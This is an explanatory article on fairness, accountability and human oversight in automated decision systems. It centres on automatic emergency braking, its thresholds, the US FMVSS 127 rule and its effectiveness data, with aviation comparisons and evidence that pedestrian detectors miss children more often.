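# When Machines Decide Without a Person: Fairness, Accountability and Assurance in Automated Systems

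## What changes when a machine stops advising and starts deciding?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to decide what happens in a particular case, with little or no human involvement at the time. Lenders use it to refuse loans, online platforms to suspend accounts, and carmakers to brake a car before a crash. In all these fields, some software informs a person and some acts without one, and the two kinds can look almost identical from outside.

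A car sold in two versions illustrates the difference. The cheaper version has forward collision warning, which alerts the driver to a likely crash but leaves the braking to the driver. The more expensive version has automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes itself when its software calculates that a crash is imminent. Both versions can use the same sensors and the same method of estimating danger from distance and closing speed. If the vehicle ahead is already turning off the road, a driver who gets only a warning can look up, see this, and carry on, whereas AEB may slow the car before the driver has looked.

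When a machine starts deciding, the point of decision moves. This is the moment when a course of action is fixed, after which its effect on someone follows. With a collision warning, that moment comes when the driver brakes or chooses not to, whereas with automatic emergency braking (AEB) it comes when an estimate in the software crosses a threshold. The driver may still be able to override the system by cancelling or reversing its action, but an override comes after the point of decision and helps only if enough time remains.

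The point at which a machine starts deciding is harder to find when a case passes through several stages. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a paper from the universities of Oxford and Bristol, describes a five-month field study of software meant to prevent falls among older people in one English local authority. The software reads the notes that social care staff write and estimates how likely a fall risk is to appear in someone's notes over the next nine months. Everyone above a set score goes on a list. Checks then remove people who have died, live in residential care or are under 65. Call-centre workers telephone the rest and choose a service for them, such as an exercise class.

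Members of the project team often reminded one another that the software did not decide what care anyone received, but one practitioner thought that sending the list to the call centre was itself a decision. That view looks stronger for people below the threshold, because nobody telephones them and so their score determines the outcome within this programme. The human checks the team discussed were mostly designed to catch people wrongly on the list, and reviewing the thousands left off it was not feasible.

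A collision warning raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Young and colleagues, in *Driving automation*, group warning systems with avoidance systems because both take over the judgement of whether an emergency exists. A driver who relies on the alert may take its silence to mean there is no danger.

### Levels, stages and loops

Engineers have had a vocabulary for these gradations since Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers might share control of remote underwater vehicles. The pair proposed levels of automation to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or it was not, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, which adds that they never intended the scale as guidance for designers. The ten levels, as the US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic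 Control* (1998) sets them out, are these:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
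| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

The most important step here is from level 5 to level 6, where the effect of a person doing nothing changes from stopping the action to letting it through. The other steps are less clear-cut, and the National Research Council treats the levels as qualitative and relative, so the scale does not measure how much control a person has lost.

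The scale also describes only the choice of an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the whole task into four kinds of function a machine might take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. The two cars match in acquisition and analysis but differ in selection. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in AI agents.

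Lawyers and managers more often talk about loops. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts alone and steps in when something looks wrong. DPEX Network's *'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand*, an article for data protection practitioners, gives the example of analysts who review alerts from a fraud monitor. "Over the loop" is used in different ways. *Singapore's AI Governance Framework* (2019), a summary of that country's official guidance, uses it for people who can adjust a system's parameters and keep partial control. DPEX Network uses it for governance of the system as a whole, which is more useful because it separates the people who set the rules from those who watch the cases.

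The four systems below recur throughout the subject. Their places on the scales are matters of judgement.

| System | What the machine takes over | Level | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning | Acquisition, analysis, one suggested action | 4 | In the loop: the driver brakes or does not |
| Automatic emergency braking | All four functions | 7 | On the loop: the driver feels the braking and may override it |
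| Credit score read by a loan officer | Acquisition, analysis, sometimes a suggestion | 4 or lower | In the loop: the officer lends or refuses |
| Automatic account suspension | All four functions | 7 to 9 | Over the loop: staff set the rules and may hear appeals |

AEB could sit at level 6 if a warning comes early enough for the driver to steer away. The credit score's level is the least settled of the four. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a report for the Council of Europe, uses a bank employee who consults an AI credit assessment as the standard case of a partly automatic decision. If the bank changes its procedure so that any score below a cut-off triggers a refusal, the same score from the same model becomes a decision at level 7 or above.

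"The person" in Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels is the operator. They were writing about underwater vehicles, which have operators but no customers, so they had no reason to consider anyone else. A system that reports every account suspension to a platform's staff is at level 7 for the staff, but may be close to level 10 for the suspended user. A pedestrian in front of a vehicle with an automatic emergency brake is in a similar position. Questions of fairness mostly concern these people, whom the scale leaves out.

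The National Research Council proposed that the more uncertain and risky a decision's consequences are, the lower its level of automation should be. Handing an aircraft from one controller to another is predictable, so it can be automated further than sending an instruction to a pilot, who may misunderstand it or be unable to comply. Emergency braking breaks this rule because it is highly automated even though its consequences are uncertain and risky. The usual defence is that there is no time to ask a person, which is seldom true of account suspensions and loan refusals.

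### Removed by design, or hollowed out

Sometimes people design human intervention out of a system. An engineer connects a collision estimate directly to the brakes, or a manager lets a fraud score close accounts. Anyone with access to the specification can see that no person intervenes.

Human judgment can also disappear while a person remains in the process. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this "quasi-automation": an otherwise automatic system includes a person only as a rubber stamp. In one of Wagner's cases, police search air passengers whom software has picked out from booking records and social media data. Officers may in theory ignore a lead, but each search also tests whether the software is targeting the right people, so the force has a reason to follow up every one. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the practice, which is weaker evidence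 than a count of ignored leads would be. Time pressure is better documented. According to the EU's border agency, border guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller.

Content moderation at Facebook, as Wagner described it in 2019, followed the same pattern. Software selected the posts, poorly paid workers had a few seconds to judge each one, and another algorithm checked their answers for consistency. Wagner also cites research that drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so they are little use as a safeguard in a sudden emergency.

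Wagner proposes seven signs for telling a real reviewer from a token one:

- how much time the reviewer has for the task
- how well qualified the reviewer is for it
- how much legal liability falls on the reviewer if the system fails (more liability is a bad sign, since it suggests that the person is there to take the blame)
- how much support the reviewer receives, including psychological support where the material is disturbing
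- how far the reviewer must adapt to the system, instead of the system serving the reviewer
- whether the reviewer can see all the relevant information
- whether the reviewer has authority to change the outcome, and regularly does so

The last sign is the easiest to count but the hardest to interpret. A reviewer who almost never disagrees with the system may be rubber-stamping its outputs, or may be carefully checking a system that is almost always right. Telling the two apart requires cases in which the system is known to be wrong. There is reason to expect some rubber-stamping even from conscientious staff. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) describes how people in a control loop grow complacent or over-reliant, and Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that officials may follow the computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. The ICO,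 Britain's data protection regulator, has said that rubber-stamped decisions still fall under the legal limits on solely automated decisions, meaning those with no meaningful human involvement.

The two kinds of loss can occur together. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner carried flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated a risk of stalling. It acted repeatedly, and pilots could not stop it with the control column in the usual way. Boeing had not told pilots MCAS existed, yet its engineers rated a failure as less than critical because they assumed pilots would be the final safeguard. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The revised MCAS acts only if two sensors agree, acts once, and never overrides a pilot using the control column.

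### What goes with the person

The most obvious loss is a person's power to veto individual decisions. Someone with that power can stop a mistake before it affects anyone, while software deciding alone repeats the mistake in every similar case until somebody notices the pattern.

Removing the person also removes their attention to unusual cases. A loan officer may notice that an applicant's missed payments all date from one stay in hospital. Most automated systems cannot accurately judge their own limits, according to Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), a law firm's digest of work by the European Data Protection Supervisor. The digest therefore lists among its myths the hope, held by some designers, that a system will recognise an unusual case and pass it to a person.

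The third thing lost is a person who can be asked for a reason. A loan officer's explanation may be mistaken or self-serving, but the applicant can dispute it, and a supervisor can compare it with the file. According to Wagner, Facebook's users could not find out whether a complaint would reach a human being.

Human decisions can be unfair too. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to help sort applicants, using admission files from earlier years. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that, according to a British medical journal, the program introduced no new bias and merely reflected that of the people who had previously selected students. But it turned their bias into a fixed rule, which was worse because it applied to everyone, but better because investigators could test it.

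### Three senses of fairness

People who call an automated system unfair may be making one of three different complaints.

People who call an automated system unfair may mean that it makes more mistakes about some groups than about others. Its miss rate is the share of real cases it fails to detect, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it acts anyway. An emergency brake would be unfair in this sense if it missed pedestrians who use wheelchairs more often than pedestrians on foot, and a suspension system would be unfair if it locked out innocent users from one ethnic group more often than those from another. The groups are usually defined by a protected characteristic, a trait such as age, sex, race or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that software can also sort people into new classes that match no such trait,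 and that this may still be unfair if it deepens social inequality.

Fairness can also mean treating like cases alike, so that two applicants with the same income and repayment record get the same answer. Software has an advantage here because fatigue and personal dislike don't affect a fixed rule. But somebody has to decide which differences count. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer whose software defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. Poorer workers may live further from the office and face more traffic and unreliable trains. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, the rule puts them at a disadvantage even when they do the job better than their colleagues. The outcome is still open to the complaint about groups, even though every applicant faces the same rule.

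The remaining sense of fairness concerns procedure. People generally expect to know that a decision is being made about them, to give their side, to hear the reasons and to have someone reconsider. A lender can provide all of this before or after a refusal. A pedestrian has no chance to give their side before an emergency brake acts, so any fair procedure has to come earlier, when engineers choose thresholds and the kinds of pedestrian to test with, or later, when someone investigates a crash. A system can therefore do well on error rates without offering its subjects any procedure, or offer a good appeals process while being wrong far more often about one group.

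### Why the logic is hidden

Judging a system by any of these standards would be easier if people could read the rule it applies. Often they cannot, for various reasons.

Many systems learn their rules from data. To build a spam filter, developers collect messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and a program finds the features that go with each label, such as certain phrases or sending addresses. The result is a set of correlations that no person wrote down. Some learned models are short enough to read, but large ones are too long even for the engineers who built them to read.

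Other systems are opaque because their owners keep them secret. In the falls-prevention project, intellectual property protection covered the component that identified risks in the case notes, so the local authority responsible for the service did not know how it worked; only the supplier did. MCAS used no machine learning, but it was obscure to pilots because Boeing did not tell them about it. The US government charged the company with fraud in 2021 for withholding information from the regulator.

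Decisions can also be too fast or too small for anyone to notice. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* notes that people can see when an automated train goes wrong, but would struggle to detect a ticketing system that charges certain passengers more. Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that each price difference may be trivial, yet some groups may consistently pay more. Few passengers would complain about one fare or know what the person in the next seat had paid. Speed makes unfairness similarly hard to detect on the road. A bystander can see that a car braked late for a pedestrian, but not whether it would have braked sooner for someone else.

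## How does an emergency brake decide, and why is no person asked?

When a car brakes by itself for a pedestrian, it does so after a series of measurements and calculations, most of which run many times a second whenever the car is moving. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an early error can affect the braking.

### From sensor to brake

Most cars with AEB have a forward-facing camera behind the windscreen, and many also have a radar at the front. The radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast the gap is closing. It works in the dark but gives only a crude idea of an object's shape. A steel plate in the road can return a stronger echo than a person. The camera is much better at shape and sideways position, but it estimates distance less directly and loses contrast in darkness, low sun, heavy rain or behind a dirty windscreen.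 Its weakness in darkness matters because 77 percent of American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gives this figure in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, its 2024 rule making AEB compulsory.

Engineers also have to decide what the software does when the two sensors disagree. If it brakes only when both detect an object, it will brake less often for things that aren't there but miss more real people than if one sensor were enough.

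Next, a model trained on labelled images labels each object in the sensor data, for example as a car, cyclist or pedestrian, and attaches a measure of confidence. The label affects everything that follows, because a pedestrian, unlike a car, can change direction within one stride. The model fails on shapes that were rare in its training images, and it can mistake a harmless pattern for an obstacle. Truck drivers have complained to American regulators that the shadow of an overpass set off their brakes, according to *NHTSA*, a report in the truckers' magazine Land Line.

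Tracking combines detections from successive moments into one object with a position, a speed and a likely path. More observations make the track more reliable, but each takes time, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in a tenth of a second. Tracking is weakest when someone steps out from behind a parked van, because the track has only just begun. It can also fail when the system keeps changing its classification of an object, as happened before an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in 2018. Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the history of their movement.

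The software uses the track to calculate time to collision, which is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. A car 25 m from an obstacle and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 2.5 s. This formula assumes that the closing speed will not change. Two cars 10 m apart at the same motorway speed have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite, but the rear car is in serious danger if the front car brakes hard. Engineers therefore usually add other measures, such as the leading car's deceleration or the braking force needed to avoid contact.

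The software then compares the result with thresholds, usually several. At the first, it warns the driver, normally with a sound and a light. A warning does nothing for a driver who is asleep, and drivers learn to ignore warnings that come too often. At a later threshold, many systems brake partially, which jolts the driver, sheds some speed and does little harm if the software is wrong. From 50 km/h, half a second of braking at 4 m/s² takes off about 7 km/h and cuts the distance then needed for a full stop from 12 m to under 9 m. At the last threshold, the system brakes as hard as it can. If the driver is already braking but too gently, it adds the missing force.

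Full braking can fail too, because the software can only roughly estimate the tyres' grip. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' trade group, told NHTSA that differences in temperature, weather and surroundings alone could change the stopping distance on one test track by 2.5 to 3 m or more.

### Why there is no time to ask

The case for leaving the driver out is that there is little time to act. A car travelling at speed *v* and braking steadily at *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with firm braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road, that is about 12 m. Without braking, the car would cover 12 m in 0.9 s, so to stop before a stationary obstacle it must start braking when the time to collision is at least 0.9 s.

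A common assumption is that a driver takes about 1.5 s to notice something unexpected, understand it and press the pedal. In that time the car travels another 21 m, so the driver needs 33 m in all to stop, or a time to collision of about 2.4 s. If the car asked for permission to brake when it was 12 m from the obstacle, it would hit it at full speed 0.9 s later, before the driver could respond.

The table gives the same calculation for other speeds, with the same braking and the same reaction time.

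| Speed | Stopping distance, braking at once | Time to collision at that point | Distance needed with a 1.5 s reaction | Time to collision at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 0.5 s | 17 m | 2.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.9 s | 33 m | 2.4 s |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.4 s | 64 m | 2.9 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.7 s | 90 m | 3.2 s |

Real systems have slightly less time than this, because brakes take a moment to build up force. In one calculation, the Alliance used a rate of 3 g per second, at which brakes take about 0.3 s to reach a full 0.9 g. At 50 km/h, this adds around 2 m to the stopping distance. Small delays matter because a braking car loses less speed in the first few metres than in the last few. A car that starts braking 0.3 s too late from 50 km/h is still travelling at about 29 km/h when it reaches the obstacle.

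Asking the driver earlier, at 33 m, would not help, because there is usually no emergency yet. A pedestrian walks more than 3 m in 2.4 s, enough to go from a safe place on the pavement to the middle of the lane, or to reach the kerb and stop. A system that requested approval that early would ask about many people who were never going to step out, and drivers would soon dismiss the requests without looking.

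NHTSA wrote its rule for crashes in which drivers do not brake, or do not brake hard enough. In many of these crashes the driver is looking at a phone or has fallen asleep, so a request for approval would go to someone who has already failed to respond. The software can keep calculating while it warns the driver, but an approval step would delay the braking until the driver answered.

Only the software can brake at 12 m, so human judgement must come earlier. This does not mean the software should be trusted with the decision in every case where it now has it.

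### A threshold set long before the event

Engineers make that judgement mostly when they set the thresholds. In an invented example, a fleet of cars passes 10,000 pedestrians who come close to their path, and 10 of them step out. With a sensitive setting, the cars brake for 9 of the 10 and for 1 percent of the others, or about 100 false brakings. With a stricter setting, they brake wrongly only about 5 times, but they brake for only 6 of the 10 who step out. Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error, but with any given sensors, engineers can lower the miss rate only by accepting a higher false alarm rate. Which setting is better depends on how bad a needless stop is compared with hitting a pedestrian.

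A miss harms the pedestrian, while a false alarm frightens the people in the car and endangers whoever is following. The car's buyer experiences the false alarms and can complain to the dealer. When NHTSA argued for regulation, it said it was unclear whether the market would spread pedestrian braking as quickly as it had spread braking for other cars, because pedestrian braking protects someone other than the vehicle's occupants.

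The US regulator, NHTSA, has largely declined to set the threshold for braking. Its 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), requires cars and light trucks to brake automatically when a collision is "imminent". When the Alliance asked for a definition, NHTSA replied in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, that the plain meaning of the word was enough. Its tests do not measure when the brakes come on, and manufacturers may choose the moment so long as their choice is not clearly erroneous.

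The emergency brake must work at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h for a pedestrian. In track tests at up to 100 km/h, the car must not touch the dummy at all. Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused both requests. The rule also includes two tests for false activation, in which the car must pass over or between harmless objects without braking hard.

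The standard lets engineers set the threshold but pushes them toward braking more readily, since a single miss on the track fails the car while false alarms count only in two staged situations. The Alliance argued that this would produce more needless braking. NHTSA answered that the petitioners had offered no compelling evidence of such an increase, and that it had weighed a risk it could not fully quantify against safety benefits it could demonstrate. That was defensible on the evidence available in 2024, although evidence was lacking partly because false alarms are hard to count.

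A simple calculation suggests why emergency braking is hardest at high speeds. A driver can often avoid an obstacle by steering, and the time this takes hardly depends on speed. Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 s. At 50 km/h, the last chance to brake comes at about the same moment as the last chance to steer, so a system that waits until then almost never interferes with the driver. At 80 km/h, the brakes have to come on 1.4 s before impact, when an attentive driver who is about to change lanes still has half a second left to start steering. NHTSA's original proposal in 2023 would have required cars to avoid contact with no help from the driver at up to 80 km/h, and at up to 100 km/h where the driver was braking as well. To stop in time from such speeds, the software must sometimes brake while the driver could still steer safely around the obstacle.

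### Override, and switching off

The law handles this conflict partly by letting the driver override the system. Many countries outside the United States apply vehicle rules from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its Regulation 152 covers AEB in cars and vans, mainly for urban driving. Under the 2020 text, the driver can take control at any time through a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard to the floor (a kick-down). UN Regulation 131, which covers trucks and buses, uses the same wording in the version on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. It adds that false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off.

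The ability to override the brake is useful to a driver who is already steering round a parked car, because the software can treat the steering as a sign that the driver is in control. It is a poor remedy for the software's mistakes, because the car can lose much of its speed before a surprised driver responds. If a car at 50 km/h brakes fully for a shadow and the driver takes 1.5 s to press the accelerator, the car will have slowed to about 7 km/h by then. On a motorway at 100 km/h, it will have slowed to about 57 km/h, with traffic behind still arriving at the original speed.

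The two regimes differ on switching the system off in advance. Regulation 152 allows a manual off switch, with safeguards against pressing it by accident. A 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* would close a gap in those safeguards by requiring at least two deliberate actions when turning off a car's stability control also turns off its emergency braking.

FMVSS 127 forbids a control whose sole purpose is to switch AEB off, except in law enforcement vehicles. A control may still disable AEB as a side effect, as a towing mode or low-range four-wheel drive might. Carmakers objected that drivers sometimes need a switch, such as in a parade, on a racetrack or behind a cycle race, where people and vehicles are deliberately close together. Volkswagen supplied data from more than 30,000 European cars built to Regulation 152. Drivers switched AEB off in fewer than 0.005 percent of more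 than 12 million trips, or about 600 trips at most. About 60 of the cars, or 0.2 percent, had AEB switched off more than ten times.

NHTSA was not persuaded, saying that American roads and driving habits differ from European ones. That may be true, but the agency offered no American figures to compare with Volkswagen's. Volkswagen wanted the switch, but its figures are the only ones in the exchange. They suggest that a well-guarded switch would lead to few deaths, and that few drivers would miss it if it were left out.

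### What automatic braking achieves

The best evidence on how well AEB works comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers and NHTSA pool their data in the partnership, and the non-profit research organisation MITRE analyses it. The partnership matched the equipment of 98 million vehicles with police crash reports. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports that AEB cut rear-end crashes by 46 percent in vehicles from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023. Automatic braking for pedestrians cut single-vehicle frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and wheelchair users, by only 9 percent.

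Nobody can count the crashes that did not happen, so the partnership used a method called quasi-induced exposure. It compares how often cars run into the vehicle ahead with how often somebody runs into them from behind. AEB should reduce the first kind of crash and leave the second alone, so the second serves as a measure of how much the cars are on the road:

effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

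If cars without AEB strike other vehicles 100 times for every 100 times they are struck, and cars with AEB do so only 51 times per 100, the effectiveness is 49 percent. The actual analysis also adjusts for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

PARTS's follow-up, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025), looked at how badly people were hurt. It used police reports from 16 states and gave a 95 percent confidence interval for each estimate.

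| Severity | Rear-end crashes, reduction with AEB | Crashes with non-motorists, reduction with pedestrian AEB |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes studied | 49.1% (48.5 to 49.7) | 8.5% (3.6 to 13.2) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% (53.8 to 56.8) | 7.9% (2.1 to 13.3) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% (36.2 to 46.9) | 10.0% (1.5 to 17.8) |

For crashes with non-motorists, the top row includes only those in which someone was at least possibly injured, because people seldom report the rest. The benefit in rear-end crashes is largest for moderate injuries and smaller for the worst ones. PARTS suggests that many of the worst crashes involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB systems do not handle well. The model did not produce stable results for deaths alone. In the results section, the reduction in all rear-end crashes is 45.5 percent for the oldest group of models and 51.6 percent for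 the newest, in line with the earlier study. The summary of the same document gives 44 and 53 percent.

PARTS knew whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the system was on at the time of the crash, which probably makes the estimates too low. PARTS considers its choice of comparison crash sound and cites research based on miles travelled in support, but this is the one place where false alarms could make the estimates too high. If needless braking causes more cars with AEB to be hit from behind, the number of "struck" crashes rises and AEB looks more effective than it is.

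Every car with AEB in the study also had forward collision warning, so the results measure the combined effect of warning and braking. They cannot show how much of the benefit comes from taking the decision away from the driver, though the arithmetic above gives reason to think a good part of it does.

NHTSA's 2024 rule cited an estimate that emergency braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27 percent, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The PARTS estimate is about a third of that, and even the top of its interval is only 13 percent. An average also cannot show whether the protection is the same for every kind of pedestrian.

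### Braking for nothing

False alarms have led to recalls. In 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because their emergency brakes could come on without cause. Land Line reports that Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, has also issued a recall over its automatic emergency brakes. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Drivers blamed shadows, as well as guardrails on bends, where the rail is straight ahead of the truck although the road curves away from it.

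Eighteen complaints are weak evidence of how often this happens. When a driver brakes late and hits someone, the police write a report, but when a truck brakes for a shadow and drives on, there is no record unless the driver complains. A rear-end crash caused by a phantom stop may be recorded as an ordinary one. This is why the miss rate of AEB is much better studied than its false alarm rate. Each driver experiences one odd event, so only the manufacturer or the regulator can see the pattern.

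A recall has an advantage over correcting human drivers when the cause is software, because a single update can remove the error from every affected vehicle that installs it.

### The disputed American deadline

FMVSS 127 gave large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply. Twenty carmakers promised in 2016 to make AEB standard, and by the end of 2023 they had fitted it to at least 95 percent of their vehicles. The rule adds a demand for much better performance, at higher speeds and in the dark. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that this would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year. According to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, the rule would cost 354 million dollars a year and bring net benefits of 5.8 to 7.3 billion dollars over the vehicles' lifetimes.

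The Alliance sued in January 2025 to have the rule struck down. The court paused the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the standard, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the 2029 deadline to 1 September 2031, and the 2030 deadline for small manufacturers to 1 September 2032. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. NHTSA's announcement is headlined *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the text describes a notice of proposed rulemaking, with 60 days for public comment after publication. *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, in the repair-shop trade magazine FenderBender, reports the change as done, and so does Land Line. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking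 Tech in New Cars*, correctly calls it a proposal.

The agency's reason is that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Its preliminary tests of 2025 models found that they still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. It also worries that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not legally sell them. The Alliance made much the same argument in 2024, using NHTSA's own test results. From 64 km/h upwards, fewer than half of the cars avoided the vehicle ahead in every run, and at 65 km/h in the dark none avoided the pedestrian dummy every time. NHTSA replied then that one car had avoided contact in most runs, that performance was improving quickly, and that the law allows it to set standards that force technology forward. The facts behind its two positions are similar, but in 2024 the agency took the best car as a sign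 of what the whole fleet could do by 2029, and in 2026 it is looking at the rest of the fleet.

Campaigners object that the delay will lead to deaths. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls it unnecessary and hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the arrival of self-driving cars, which themselves depend on automatic braking. The trade group welcomed the proposal but wants substantive changes as well as more time. It argues that without them, cars will brake unpredictably and some models may disappear from the market.

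The notice's request for data may be its most useful part. NHTSA is asking for evidence on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, which it found missing in 2024. If carmakers supply it, the debate over thresholds can draw on data from both sides of the trade-off.

### Two arrangements from aviation

Aircraft have faced the same choice between alerting a person and acting without one, and aviation has settled it differently for different dangers.

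Airliners carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system, known as TCAS, which tracks other aircraft through their transponders. Like AEB, it estimates the time left before the closest approach. When that time falls to between 15 and 35 s, depending on altitude, it issues an instruction to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Normally the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre and is expected to begin within about 5 s. The designers left this action to the pilot because there is time for a person to act.

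That choice has had its own drawbacks. In 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gave two aircraft coordinated instructions. One crew followed them and descended. An air traffic controller had told the other crew to descend as well, and they did so although TCAS was telling them to climb. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died. Pilots now have clear orders to follow TCAS over the controller, and some Airbus models can fly the manoeuvre on autopilot. A pilot who must always obey an instruction has little left to do except notice if something is badly wrong.

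The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, has flown on American F-16s since 2014 and takes full control of the jet to keep it from hitting the ground. Pilots can black out in hard turns or become so absorbed in a target that they fly into the ground, and earlier warnings could not help an unconscious pilot. The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continually calculates the path of an emergency recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard. It acts only when that path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground. The pilot can override the system, which has saved more than ten pilots.

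Auto GCAS shares AEB's justification, since there is no time to ask and the pilot may be unable to answer. Its threshold makes it easier to accept. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would soon have switched off a system that interfered with them, so the engineers set it to act only after a competent pilot would already have pulled up. An emergency brake in town can come close to this standard, because at 50 km/h the last moment to brake is also about the last moment to steer. At motorway speeds, a brake that is to avoid the crash altogether must act while the driver could still steer clear. Auto GCAS also has an easier prediction to make, because the ground is fixed and mapped and it needs to calculate only where its own aircraft will go, while a car's software must predict what a pedestrian will do in the next second.

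## Whom does automatic braking protect less, and who would notice?

PARTS found an average benefit of about 9 percent for pedestrian braking, but some people could benefit greatly and others not at all. Evidence about such differences comes mostly from researchers who run detection software on stored images, and from motoring organisations that drive cars at dummies.

### Children in camera images

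*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) compared how often eight pedestrian detectors missed people of different ages, sexes and skin tones. A pedestrian detector is a model that detects people in a camera image and draws a box around each one it finds. Four specialise in pedestrians, and the other four also detect cars and other objects. The study later appeared in a journal as *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

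The 8,311 images came from four datasets that vehicle cameras recorded in real traffic. Only one dataset had labels for skin tone and none had them for age or sex, so two annotators judged from appearance whether each person was male or female, and a child or an adult. An arbitrator helped settle disagreements. The annotators skipped anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so the results leave out many of the hardest cases. A detector got credit for a pedestrian if its box and the true box overlapped on more than half of the area they covered together.

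On average the detectors missed 43.9 percent of the children and 23.8 percent of the adults. Li and colleagues give the gap as 20.14 percent, but this is a difference in percentage points. In relative terms, the miss rate for children was nearly twice the rate for adults. Every detector did worse on children, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Its size varied a good deal, as four of the detectors illustrate:

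| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Children's miss rate ÷ adults' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The detectors that were best at finding adults put children at the greatest relative disadvantage. A child is still much safer with Cascade R-CNN than with PRNet, so this relative disadvantage alone would be a bad reason to choose PRNet. But a carmaker that buys a more accurate detector should not assume that it finds children as well as it finds adults.

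Li and colleagues attribute much of the gap to size. Children take up fewer pixels, and the pedestrians the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. A child 1.1 m tall looks as tall as a 1.8 m adult who is more than one and a half times as far away. If a detector first detects the adult at 50 m, it will first detect the child at about 31 m. At 50 km/h the car can stop in 12 m, so either distance is enough. At 100 km/h it needs 48 m, so it could stop for the adult but would hit the child at about 60 km/h.

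The gap may be avoidable even if its cause is physical, because engineers choose the camera's resolution and the images the model learns from. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels in this study were children, so a model trained on a similar mix would have few examples of them.

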